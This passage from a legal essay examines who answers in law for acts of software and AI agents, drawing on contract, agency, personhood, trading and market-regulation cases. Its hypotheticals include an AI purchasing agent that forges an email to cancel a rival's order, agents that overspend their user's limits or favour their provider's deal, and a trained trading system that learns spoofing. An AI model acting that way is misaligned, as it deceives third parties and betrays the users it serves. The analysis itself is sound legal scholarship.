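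Courts reasoned this way about machines long before AI. In a 1933 American case that Seng and Tan cite, a coin-operated device sold gas "without any working human agency". In a Singapore case, a retailer's website automatically confirmed orders for laser printers at absurdly low prices. The judge held that the retailer had made the contracts, but set them aside because of the pricing mistake.

For harm outside contract, Seng and Tan rely on negligence, under which the user is liable for her own failure to take care in choosing, testing, operating and monitoring the program. They argue that vicarious liability does not apply because it requires a wrongdoer, and a program cannot be one.

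### An act the user could not have predicted

Suppose the workshop owner replaces her old program with an AI agent. After using it for a year without trouble, she tells it to get 200 brass hinges by Friday. The supplier has only 200 left and has promised them to a rival workshop. The agent emails the supplier in the rival's name to cancel the rival's order, then buys the hinges. The rival loses a job worth $6,000.

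Seng and Tan deny that surprises of this kind show any independent will. They give the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course 37 seconds after launch and was destroyed, a loss of about 370 million dollars. The cause seemed mysterious until investigators found a simple software bug. They also discuss the Go program AlphaGo, which in 2016 played a move that commentators first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. They argue that in both cases the software stayed within parameters that humans had defined.

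This is a good answer to anyone who infers that software has a mind because it did something surprising. It is a weaker reason for attributing the act to the user, because engineers set the parameters in both examples. The workshop owner wrote one sentence, and a software company did the rest of the work. Seng and Tan also relied on the premise that software could not handle a wide variety of novel tasks, which was true in 2021 but is no longer true of AI agents. Their argument that software has no legal personality does not depend on that premise and still holds.

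Under the instrumentality principle, the purchase of the hinges counts as the owner's. The forged email is harder because, even if a court attributes it to her, a claim for deceit requires that she knew the message was false or didn't care whether it was true, and she didn't know about it. A negligence claim fails too if she chose a reputable product and supervised it sensibly. The rival would then have to show that the software company was at fault or had sold a defective product.

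Seng and Tan think such problems of proof are manageable. Courts can order the parties to disclose logs, and under the rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") they can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident. These methods help a victim who cannot identify the careless person, but not one who suffered a loss even though everyone was careful.

### What an agent is, and what authority does

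*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) reproduces the Restatement's definition of agency as a relationship between two persons. The principal shows that she wants the agent to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees. The agent also owes her loyalty, so he must put her interests ahead of his own in everything he does for her.

A program cannot satisfy this definition because an inanimate object can be neither a principal nor an agent, as the Restatement's drafters said in comments that Seng and Tan quote. A child too young to bind herself can still bind a parent when she shops online with the parent's permission. But the computer she uses is not the parent's agent "because it is not a person".

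An agent has actual authority to do what the principal told him to, and whatever he reasonably understands to be necessary to do it. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent who may spend up to $100 to get a document delivered by ten the next morning. He could reasonably choose a $95 courier over the $75 post if the post had been unreliable lately. If he spends $150, he has probably exceeded his authority and would have to pay the extra $50 himself.

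Apparent authority protects outsiders who cannot see the principal's instructions. It applies when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe the agent has authority. If the workshop owner had introduced a human buyer to the supplier as the man who does her ordering, she would have to pay for his routine purchases, even if she had privately told him to spend no more than 500 dollars. She might not have to pay for 4,000 hinges, because a supplier who knew the size of her business would have little reason to believe she had approved them.

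When an agent exceeds both kinds of authority, the contract does not bind the principal unless she later approves it. If she doesn't, the supplier can sue the agent, because someone who claims to act for another implicitly promises that he has authority to do so. Seng and Tan find it hard to see how a program could make such a promise or how anyone could enforce it. If courts applied these rules to the workshop's program, the owner could refuse an unauthorised order and the supplier would have nobody else to sue.

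Such cases could be common. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describe an experiment in which AI shopping agents bought phones at prices substantially above the user's maximum about 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, a shop that sold such agents 1,000 phones would have about 100 sales that buyers could dispute, and its staff could not tell which ones. Newer agents may well do better, but sellers would still have to rely heavily on apparent authority to hold buyers to these sales.

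### Applying agency rules anyway

Samir Chopra and Laurence White, whose arguments Seng and Tan set out to answer, think the analogy between software and human agents is close enough to be useful. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), they point out that an agent needs less legal capacity than a principal, as the shopping child shows. They also argue that a program exercises a kind of discretion, because it may make a different decision than its user would have. The law could therefore give a program authority to make contracts without making it a person.

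Chopra and White's best argument against the tool classification is about errors. A bidder in an online auction may enter the wrong maximum price, the bidding program may make a contract that she never authorised, or the program may malfunction. They object that the tool classification makes the bidder primarily liable for all three. They would leave her with the cost of her own wrong instruction. For the other two errors, the loss would initially fall on her or the seller, who could then recover it from the company operating the program. Seng and Tan reply that an auction site involves separate programs for the bidder, the seller and the site, and that malfunctions are the site's risk because it developed and runs them all. Their reply works for a large auction site but is less convincing for the workshop, which rents a program from one company and uses it to buy from another.

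The law professor Lauren Scholz, quoted by Gilbert + Tobin, borrows only part of agency law. She would treat algorithms as "constructive agents", meaning that courts would use agency rules to work out the obligations of the company behind an algorithm without regarding the algorithm as a person. Gilbert + Tobin also report a proposal by a writer named Oliver, who considers agency unnecessary. In his view, someone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is openly offering to accept whatever terms it negotiates, so courts would not need to ask what the program believed. The drawback is that the user is bound by those terms however bad they are, without the protection that a limit on the program's authority would give.

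In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School are more concerned with harm than with contracts. They worry that companies could escape any rule that requires an intention by using software that has none. They would apply objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, or presume that actors intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do. These standards would bind the people and organisations that design, deploy and use the software. A court could then judge the forged email by what a reasonable person in the sender's position would have done, without having to find intent in the program.

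Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company answers for what its human writers publish and for contracts its human representatives sign. He argues that if it could disown the same work when software did it, it would have a reason to replace the humans. He mentions Air Canada, which tried to disown its chatbot's promise of a discount and lost.

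Schneier wants to stop companies from avoiding responsibility, but agency law would only partly do that. It protects the deployer from an unwanted contract better than the tool classification does, because a principal can argue that her agent exceeded his authority. But she is more exposed when an outsider is injured, because agency law brings in vicarious liability. Under that rule, the workshop owner would owe the rival its 6,000 dollars for the forged email, however careful she had been, if the court accepted that the program had committed a wrong.

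Riedl and Desai raise an objection that applies to both. Agency law works partly by threatening the agent with penalties, which cannot affect software. When software replaces the agent, the principal also loses any claim like the one for the extra 50 dollars, and an injured outsider has one fewer defendant to sue.

Riedl and Desai illustrate a further problem, disloyalty, with a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her AI agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and pays the higher price because its provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have broken his duty of loyalty, but the program owes no duties, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer. The provider is the obvious candidate for the duty, because it can agree to act for her and can pay if it doesn't.

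### Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as agent

An American court has considered whether the company that supplies the software can be the agent. Workday sells software that employers use to sort job applications. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. Workday was not hiring for itself, so his lawyers had to explain why employment law applied to it.

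American discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's case against Workday to proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers who used its software. On the facts Mobley alleged, those employers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting some applicants and moving others forward, which their own staff traditionally did. She saw no reason to distinguish between delegating that job to people and delegating it to a company whose software does it.

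The agent here is Workday, a corporation that can make agreements, owe duties and pay damages. The software is only the means by which it did the employers' work. The judge used agency to bring the agent itself within the statute, whereas courts usually use it to make a principal answer for someone else. The claims she allowed concern disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a protected group without sufficient justification. They require no proof of intent to discriminate, so the court doesn't have to look for a state of mind in Workday or its program.

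No court has decided whether the software discriminated, but the case has grown. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective action for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 did, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In June 2026, Workday failed to have the claims under California law dismissed, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported.

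On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to refuse the broader class actions that the applicants want. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and says that each of its more than 11,500 customers switches on and configures the features. That argument is serious if customers do set the criteria, but less persuasive for any ranking that Workday's own models produce. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives 9 March 2027 as the date of the hearing about the age collective.

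### Amazon v. Perplexity: the user as the one who acts

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and under a similar California law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity on 9 March 2026 to keep its AI agents out of Amazon's systems. The appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

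According to Stockopedia, one appeal judge at the June hearing wondered whether the user was "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. If so, Perplexity would be the one gaining access. Another judge asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

On 4 August 2026, the panel ruled that it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains the technical facts behind the ruling. Comet runs on the user's own computer. From there, the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). EFF, a digital rights group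 that had filed a brief in the case, noted that this made the question of an AI agent's intent irrelevant.

Under this law, then, the Assistant's visit to the store counts as the user's own visit. The panel in effect applied the instrumentality principle without naming it. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the judges also thought that holding Perplexity liable could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping it, and that Congress was unlikely to have wanted this.

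Treating the user as the actor also has a disadvantage for her. In a comment on the ruling beneath McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users. The panel noted that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service, which its customers have agreed to. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, and users who had sent it shopping saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violated those terms.

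The tool in this case also had two operators. The user said what she wanted, and Perplexity's servers worked out how to get it. The judges acknowledged that the Assistant needed both, but decided only who had entered Amazon's computers. Goldman expects courts to examine more closely what providers do for their users, and to treat a provider as the actor once it crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line". The panel expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. This difficulty did not arise for Judge Lin in the Workday case, because she was asking who did the employers' work rather than whose computer had made the connection.

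The ruling concerned only a temporary order, so the lawsuit continues. The appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If evidence supports this accusation, the technical account behind the ruling could change.

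### The program as a legal person

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots might in the long run become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution changed no law, and it also listed other options, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Parliament later retreated from the idea, stating in an October 2020 resolution that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

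The case for a legal person with its own money is mainly practical. Suppose the developer and users of every purchasing agent had to provide it with a fund of 50,000 dollars. The rival workshop could claim its 6,000 dollars from the fund without proving whether the owner or the software company had been careless. The owner and the company would know in advance how much they could lose, as shareholders do. Unlike the Roman peculium, the fund would belong to the AI agent, so no master could take it away.

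If the AI agent caused 200,000 dollars of damage, the fund would run out after paying 50,000, and the victims would have to seek the other 150,000 elsewhere. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant object in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from the consequences of their own conduct. A company could give its riskiest work to an electronic person with very little money and let it take the blame.

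The International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that bought and sold tin to stabilise its price, ran out of money in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors tried to sue the member states. In 1989, Britain's highest court held that they could not, because the council was a separate legal person and the debts were its own.

A legislature could require a bigger fund, or allow victims to sue the people behind the AI agent for the rest. But with those safeguards, it is not clear what the new legal person adds, since compulsory insurance for the owner could pay the rival the same 6,000 dollars. Seng and Tan also mention practical obstacles. One AI agent may consist of several others, so a registrar would have to decide which of them was the person. Gilbert + Tobin report that Mortimer, a Canadian commentator, worries that corporations would use such systems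 as scapegoats.

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Mukherjee and Chang cite two bans, Idaho's from 2022 and Utah's from 2024. In between, North Dakota's legislature excluded AI from its general definition of a person. These laws also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment, so their drafters were not concerned only with AI. A 2025 Ohio bill went further, proposing to bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors and to make owners and developers responsible for the harm the systems cause.

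The bans in Idaho, Utah and North Dakota keep a program from being the defendant, but they don't determine who should be the defendant instead. They also don't prevent the most obvious workaround. One proposal that Seng and Tan discuss would have businesses set up an ordinary company for each AI agent they use. That company would already be a legal person, and it could let software make its purchases while having only 1,000 dollars in the bank. To collect more than that, a creditor would have to persuade a court to disregard the company and hold its owners liable, which courts do only in exceptional cases.

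## Algorithmic trading: whose knowledge and intent count when programs trade

Contract statutes determine whose order a program has placed, but not what that person knew or intended. Often this doesn't matter, but it does when one side wants to escape a deal because the other knew of a mistake, or when a prosecutor has to prove that a trader meant to deceive the market. Courts have faced both problems in financial markets, where programs trade with each other in large amounts and usually nobody watches the individual trade.

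### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine, a Singapore company, ran a cryptocurrency exchange. It was also the exchange's main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers could find someone to trade with. Its chief technical officer estimated that it did about 98 per cent of the market making there. A program called the Quoter placed Quoine's orders, using prices it collected from other exchanges.

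On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but overlooked the changes this required to the Quoter. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The existing orders ran out over the next six days. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes what happened next.

Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, were trading with ether they had borrowed from Quoine. The exchange's software continually checked whether borrowers could repay by calculating the cost of closing their positions at the prices then on offer. On 19 April, few offers remained and the calculation went badly wrong. Both borrowers failed the check, so the software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

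That price came from B2C2, an English firm that also made markets on the exchange. Its software normally based its prices on the 20 best orders there. Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed almost all of the software, realised that there might one day be no usable orders, so he gave it a fallback price, known as a "deep price", of 10 bitcoin for one ether. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin for one ether, it would have received about 12 bitcoin.

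Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, relying on a term of the exchange's user agreement that made a filled order irreversible. Quoine had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that the warning was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given users sufficient notice of it. Quoine's main argument for treating the trades as invalid was unilateral mistake. It argued that the borrowers believed they were buying at close to the market price, and that B2C2 knew or should have known they were wrong.

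### The programmer's knowledge

Singapore has two versions of this doctrine. At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew about the mistake. Equity, a more flexible set of rules that courts developed to prevent injustice, lets a judge set the contract aside if the other party ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. Both versions require a person whose knowledge counts as B2C2's, and nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening.

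Quoine asked the judges to imagine that the parties had met on a trading floor just before the trades. The judges rejected this by four to one as "wholly artificial". The parties had chosen to let their programs make contracts that no one would see in advance, and had not bargained for a chance to review them. The majority held that when deterministic programs make a contract, a court must examine the programmer's state of mind. Such a program does only what its programmer has told it to do, so its output can be traced back to the programmer.

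The trial judge had reached the same view, and critics objected that no programmer can know about a mistake that has not happened yet. The majority replied that the programmer need not foresee the details. It said a judge should ask whether the programmer wrote the program with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and whether the programmer was acting to take advantage of such a mistake.

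The trial judge had concentrated on what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. On appeal, the majority also considered anything learned up to the moment of the contract, whether by the program's author or by whoever was running it. Otherwise someone could discover a mistake, leave the program running to profit from it, and rely on his innocence when he wrote the code. If Boonen had noticed on 16 April that the exchange was running out of orders and had left the deep price in place in the hope of a windfall, this would have counted against B2C2.

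There was no evidence that he had. Boonen had tried higher fallback prices, including 50 bitcoin, before settling on 10. The trial judge accepted that the software needed a starting price to run, and that Boonen wanted to protect B2C2 if a trade took place in such strange conditions. Boonen knew that the order book might become empty, but he thought a trade at the deep price unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. Nor had he thought about borrowers whose positions the exchange might close automatically. The trial judge called his programming opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed. Boonen would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events", from the fault in the Quoter to the trades themselves.

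Quoine's best evidence was an email that Boonen sent the next morning, headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine said this proved Boonen knew there had been a mistake. The majority answered that it showed only what he knew after the trades, which was too late to be relevant. They added that a man who had designed his program to exploit such a mistake would hardly have reacted this way.

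The majority also rejected Quoine's plea on the separate ground that the borrowers had made no mistake about a term of the contract. In their view, the programs on both sides had set the prices exactly as their designers intended, and the borrowers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would not fail. That ground was enough to defeat the plea at common law, so a later court could treat the programmer test as a second line of reasoning, although the majority set it out at length.

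The distinction between terms and assumptions could hurt the workshop owner whose program ordered 4,000 hinges. She believed that the program would stop at 500 dollars, and the supplier would call this an assumption about how a machine behaves. If a court agreed, she might lose at common law even though the supplier's clerk had guessed her mistake. The majority relied on *Statoil*, an English case in which a company could enforce a settlement even though it had noticed that the other side had the wrong date in mind and said nothing. But she has a good reply, because the programs in the Singapore case worked as intended, whereas hers exceeded its limit and offered to buy a quantity she had ruled out, and quantity is a term. She would not need this argument under Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, which does not require a mistake about a term.

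### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a retired British judge who sat on the Singapore court, agreed that the common-law version did not fit the case, but he would have set the trades aside in equity, based on what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of them. Anyone who knew the market would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong, as Boonen did the next morning. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and people who trade through them have not agreed to accept the results of an obvious breakdown.

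Mance thought the majority's test was almost impossible to satisfy. A programmer would have to foresee the particular breakdown, which nobody can do, or know that every trade that might take place at his price would be a mistake. Boonen could always answer that he was guarding against some unfathomable market event, even though none had ever occurred. When people make a deal face to face, a judge takes account of market conditions on the day, and Mance saw no reason to ignore them just because computers had made the deal.

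He did not think Quoine's carelessness settled the matter either, because the same question would have arisen if a mouse had eaten through the cable to the Quoter and no one had been at fault. He would have protected innocent third parties by letting a court refuse to undo a trade if the bitcoin had already passed to a buyer who paid a normal price. This was a real possibility, because B2C2's software had sold slightly less than a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades.

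On these facts, Mance's result seems fairer. B2C2 received 3,093 bitcoin for something worth about 12, and under the majority's test a programmer is safer the less he thinks about how his program might profit from other people's errors. The case for the majority's approach is stronger when prices are less extreme. Everyone can see the error in a price 250 times the market price, but traders would disagree about one only one and a half times the market price, and a judge would have to decide months later which trades had been unthinkable. Until then, a trader who had resold what he bought wouldn't know whether his purchase would stand.

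An exchange can avoid much of this difficulty by putting a clear cancellation rule in its user contracts, for example for trades more than 30 per cent away from a reference price. It can then apply the rule without inquiring into anyone's state of mind. Quoine had tried something similar, but posted its warning where users might never see it.

Quoine lost the contract claim, and the court left the amount of damages for a later hearing. But the court overturned a finding that Quoine had held B2C2's bitcoin on trust. The trial judge had already refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much since the trades that handing it over would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

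### When nobody chose the price

The majority stated its test for deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, especially for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Determinism seems the wrong test. Engineers can freeze a trained neural network so that it always gives the same output for the same input, even though none of them chose that output. A simple program that waits for a random time before placing each order is not deterministic, but its author knows what it will offer. The Singapore Court of Appeal also mentioned that B2C2's software could not develop its own responses to varying conditions. This matters more than determinism, because Boonen had chosen the number 10 and a court could ask him why.

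Suppose B2C2 had instead used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out strategies and training strengthens those that earn the most. The system is trained in a simulated market where orders sometimes run out. It learns to price one ether at 10 bitcoin when this happens, because a forced buyer occasionally pays. None of the engineers chose this price, and perhaps none noticed it.

Part of the majority's test would still work. An employee who saw the absurd offers on a screen and left the system running to profit from them would have the relevant knowledge. So would engineers who studied the simulations, saw that much of the profit came from other people's mistakes, and released the system for that reason. A judge could also treat engineers as knowing what they had deliberately avoided finding out, because Singapore law equates wilful blindness with actual knowledge.

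If the engineers never looked, the common law plea would fail. In equity, a judge might say that a reasonable firm would have checked, but would still have to find unconscionable conduct, which is difficult when nobody knew what the system was doing. The firm could then keep the windfall because it understood its own system badly, which gives firms a poor incentive.

Mance's approach avoids this problem, since a judge can ask what a reasonable trader would have thought of a trade regardless of how the system arrived at the price. But his test only helps to undo a bargain. It would be wrong to imprison someone because a hypothetical reasonable trader would have recognised a mistake.

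### Spoofing and the intent to cancel

Congress made spoofing a crime in 2010 in the Dodd-Frank financial reforms. The statute defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A spoofer places large orders that he does not want anyone to accept. Other traders see them, conclude that supply or demand has changed, and adjust their prices. The spoofer then trades at the new price and withdraws the large orders.

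The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes how a futures trader automated this. In one round, Michael Coscia offered to sell five copper contracts at 32755, slightly above the market price. His software then placed large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750. This looked like rising demand, and he sold his five contracts at the price he wanted. The software then reversed the process, placing an order to buy five contracts at 32750 and orders to sell 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765. The price fell, Coscia bought his five contracts, and the software cancelled the large orders.

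The whole round took about two-thirds of a second and gained him the smallest possible price step on five contracts. He repeated it tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks in 2011 and made 1.4 million dollars. A trader at one competing firm testified that the firm had lost 10,000 dollars in an hour of trading with him.

Cancelling an order is legal. Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders, and that nothing tangible distinguished his intent from theirs. The appeal judges replied that a legitimate trader is willing to trade when he places an order and may cancel it if something happens afterwards, whereas a spoofer already intends to cancel when he places it. The prosecutors therefore had to prove what Coscia intended for orders that his software placed and withdrew within fractions of a second.

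They did so partly through the instructions Coscia had given months earlier to Jeremiah Park, who designed his programs. Park testified that Coscia wanted something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market, which Park took to mean provoking a reaction from other algorithms. Park designed the software to cancel the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or if another trader accepted part of one, or once the small order had gone through. The small orders had no such protection against being filled. When officials asked Coscia about this difference, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed."

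Statistics supported Park's account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36 per cent of Coscia's small orders led to trades, but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones did. Fewer than 1 per cent of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent of other high-frequency traders' large orders. The jury convicted him, the trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the appeal judges upheld the conviction and the sentence. They said that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but that a jury could easily infer his intent from all of it together.

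Park was a witness in this trial, and his customer's intent counted. In the Singapore case, the programmer's knowledge counted, but the programmer, Boonen, was also a director of the firm that used the program. Most traders did not write the software they use. If a judge applied the Singapore test only to whoever wrote the code, a trader could protect himself by telling his programmer as little as possible. The majority's reference to "the person running the algorithm" allows a more sensible reading, under which the customer's knowledge counts too.

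### If a model discovers the tactic itself

Suppose a firm asks its engineers for a profitable trading system and says nothing about decoys. During training, the system learns to place large orders and quickly cancel them because this earns more. Its trading record might look exactly like Coscia's. A prosecutor would have the statistics, but no conversation like the one with Park and no cancellation rules written by a person. The training process would have produced the behaviour by automatically adjusting numbers in the system, so no engineer could testify to having chosen it.

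At Coscia's trial, the statistics helped the jury infer what he intended. If no person had chosen the strategy, the same statistics would show only what the system does. An AI agent that plans in words might write in its log that it will cancel an order before anyone can accept it. That entry would be strong evidence of how the orders came about, but the statute applies to a "person", so the prosecutor would still need somebody who had read the entry or otherwise adopted the plan.

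The training process might provide such a person. If engineers had rewarded the system for moving prices with orders that it later cancelled, this would be close to Coscia's instruction to Park. Test results could also be evidence of intent. If a compliance officer had warned the head of trading that 99.9 per cent of the large orders were cancelled within a second, and he had kept the system running because it made money, a jury might well infer that he intended the cancellations from then on. His lawyer would answer that he knew the orders would probably be cancelled but did not intend it, and the Seventh Circuit described the required state of mind as a present intent to cancel. For trades before the warning, the prosecutor would probably have no spoofing case. Nor could the prosecutor rely on commodities fraud, of which the jury also convicted Coscia, because it requires fraudulent intent.

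Ayres and Balkin's proposal to presume that people intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do would make such prosecutions easier. The presumption is more attractive for compensation claims than for crimes punishable by years in prison. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is less drastic. It defines manipulation to include orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A regulator can therefore act against a firm without proving that anyone meant to cancel the orders, and people who did mean to can still be punished criminally.

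Regulators can also make it harder for a firm to stay ignorant of what its systems do. In February 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator published non-binding guidance on algorithmic trading that also covers AI (ESMA 2026). According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, compliance staff at firms that use AI should understand how it affects their algorithms' decisions. Firms should also consider the particular risks of techniques such as reinforcement learning when they design limits on orders.

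Investment Executive reports a warning that many minor recalibrations can add up, unchecked, to a large and unexpected change in what a model does. A system could drift into spoofing this way without any engineer making a decision that looked important. The guidance suggests that firms consider new tests when they retrain a system, and notes that they must approve and record every material change. These records would help a prosecutor find out who knew what and when, but they cannot establish intent if nobody had it.

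### The algorithm's name in a transaction report

Investment firms in the EU must report details of their trades to national regulators, which use the data to look for market abuse. Delegated Regulation 2017/590 governs what the reports contain. Article 8 requires the firm to identify, in field 57, the "person or computer algorithm" that decided to buy or sell. The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision* is the British version of this article. Article 9 similarly requires the firm to identify, in field 59, who or what determined how the trade was carried out, for example by choosing the exchange.

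The firm gives each algorithm its own designation, in place of the passport or national insurance number that would identify a person. The designation must be unique to that code or trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently and never reassign it. Suppose a fund manager's system, ALGO417, decides to buy 10,000 shares for a client whose money the firm manages at its own discretion, and a second program, EXEC09, chooses the exchanges. The firm's report lists ALGO417 for the decision and EXEC09 for the execution. If a regulator later notices something suspicious, it can look up every other trade reported with the same designations.

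The firm uses field 57 only for its own investment decisions, so it would not have used the field if the client had chosen the shares himself. When several employees decide together, the firm must name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it has set beforehand. When an algorithm decides, article 8 does not require the firm to name an employee as well as the algorithm.

The regulation describes the algorithm as "responsible for the investment decision". This is better read as saying that the decision came from that piece of code, because article 8 is about identification and attaches no duty or penalty to the algorithm. On that reading, the description is true. It would be a legal fiction if it meant that the algorithm had to answer for the decision, and an odd one, because an algorithm has no means of doing so.

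Firms still have to follow these rules, although the EU plans to replace the reporting system. Legislators changed the underlying law in March 2024, but Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings* notes that matching changes to the detailed regulation have been delayed. In July 2026, ESMA's *Final Report On the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* recommended a system in which firms report each trade only once for several purposes. It could begin in the second half of 2031 at the earliest. Until then, ESMA wants national regulators to give less priority to a short list of optional fields, such as one about short selling, but the list does not include the fields that name the algorithm. Britain is reviewing its own reporting rules.

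### The firm's duty to control its programs

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, makes the firm responsible for controlling its trading systems. The PRA Rulebook's *Algorithmic Trading*, a British rule derived from that article, requires firms to have effective controls so that their trading systems are resilient, stay within suitable limits and do not send erroneous orders. A firm can therefore break the rule even if nobody there intended a particular order or knew about it.

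The February guidance, available in RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), applies article 17 to software from outside suppliers. A firm that buys or rents an algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the trading rules. It must be able to stop the algorithm without the supplier's consent. The firm also cannot avoid the rules by having an employee click to approve each order if an algorithm determined the order's price, quantity or timing.

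The guidance also covers orders that one company's algorithm generates and another company executes. The executing company is "deemed to be engaging in algorithmic trading". This wording resembles a deeming clause, but it names a company as the actor instead of the software. Similarly, a firm that gives clients direct electronic access to an exchange must ensure that they comply with the rules, even if the clients are regulated firms.

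"Solely responsible" covers only the firm's obligations to its regulator. A client who lost money because of a faulty algorithm would need a separate claim for compensation, and the firm might have a claim against its supplier under their contract. RegAlert reproduces ESMA's advice that such contracts should clearly divide the work of testing, monitoring and record-keeping, but this division does not transfer accountability.

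### Knight Capital and the American rules

American regulators also hold firms responsible for controlling their software. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 requires brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to have controls that limit their financial exposure and stop erroneous orders. The SEC first penalised a breach of this market access rule after one of the most expensive software failures in trading history.

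In the summer of 2012, the broker Knight Capital updated the software that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, that server began running a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function no longer recognised when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. It traded over 397 million shares and lost more than 460 million dollars.

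Nobody at Knight wanted these trades, and the SEC did not need to claim that anybody did. It faulted Knight for, among other things, not requiring a second technician to review the installation and not adequately comparing the orders leaving the system with those coming in. Before trading began that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

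That was less than 3 per cent of what the trades had cost. Knight bore most of the loss because the orders counted as its own, so it had to honour them however little its staff knew. Exchanges cancelled the trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest. The rules for cancelling trades were based on price movements, so the exchanges did not have to decide what Knight's programmers or the other traders had known.

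In January 2017, FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulatory body, began requiring registration for anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares. The person who supervises this work day to day must also register, and both must pass an examination for securities traders. A programmer who only writes code to someone else's design generally does not have to register.

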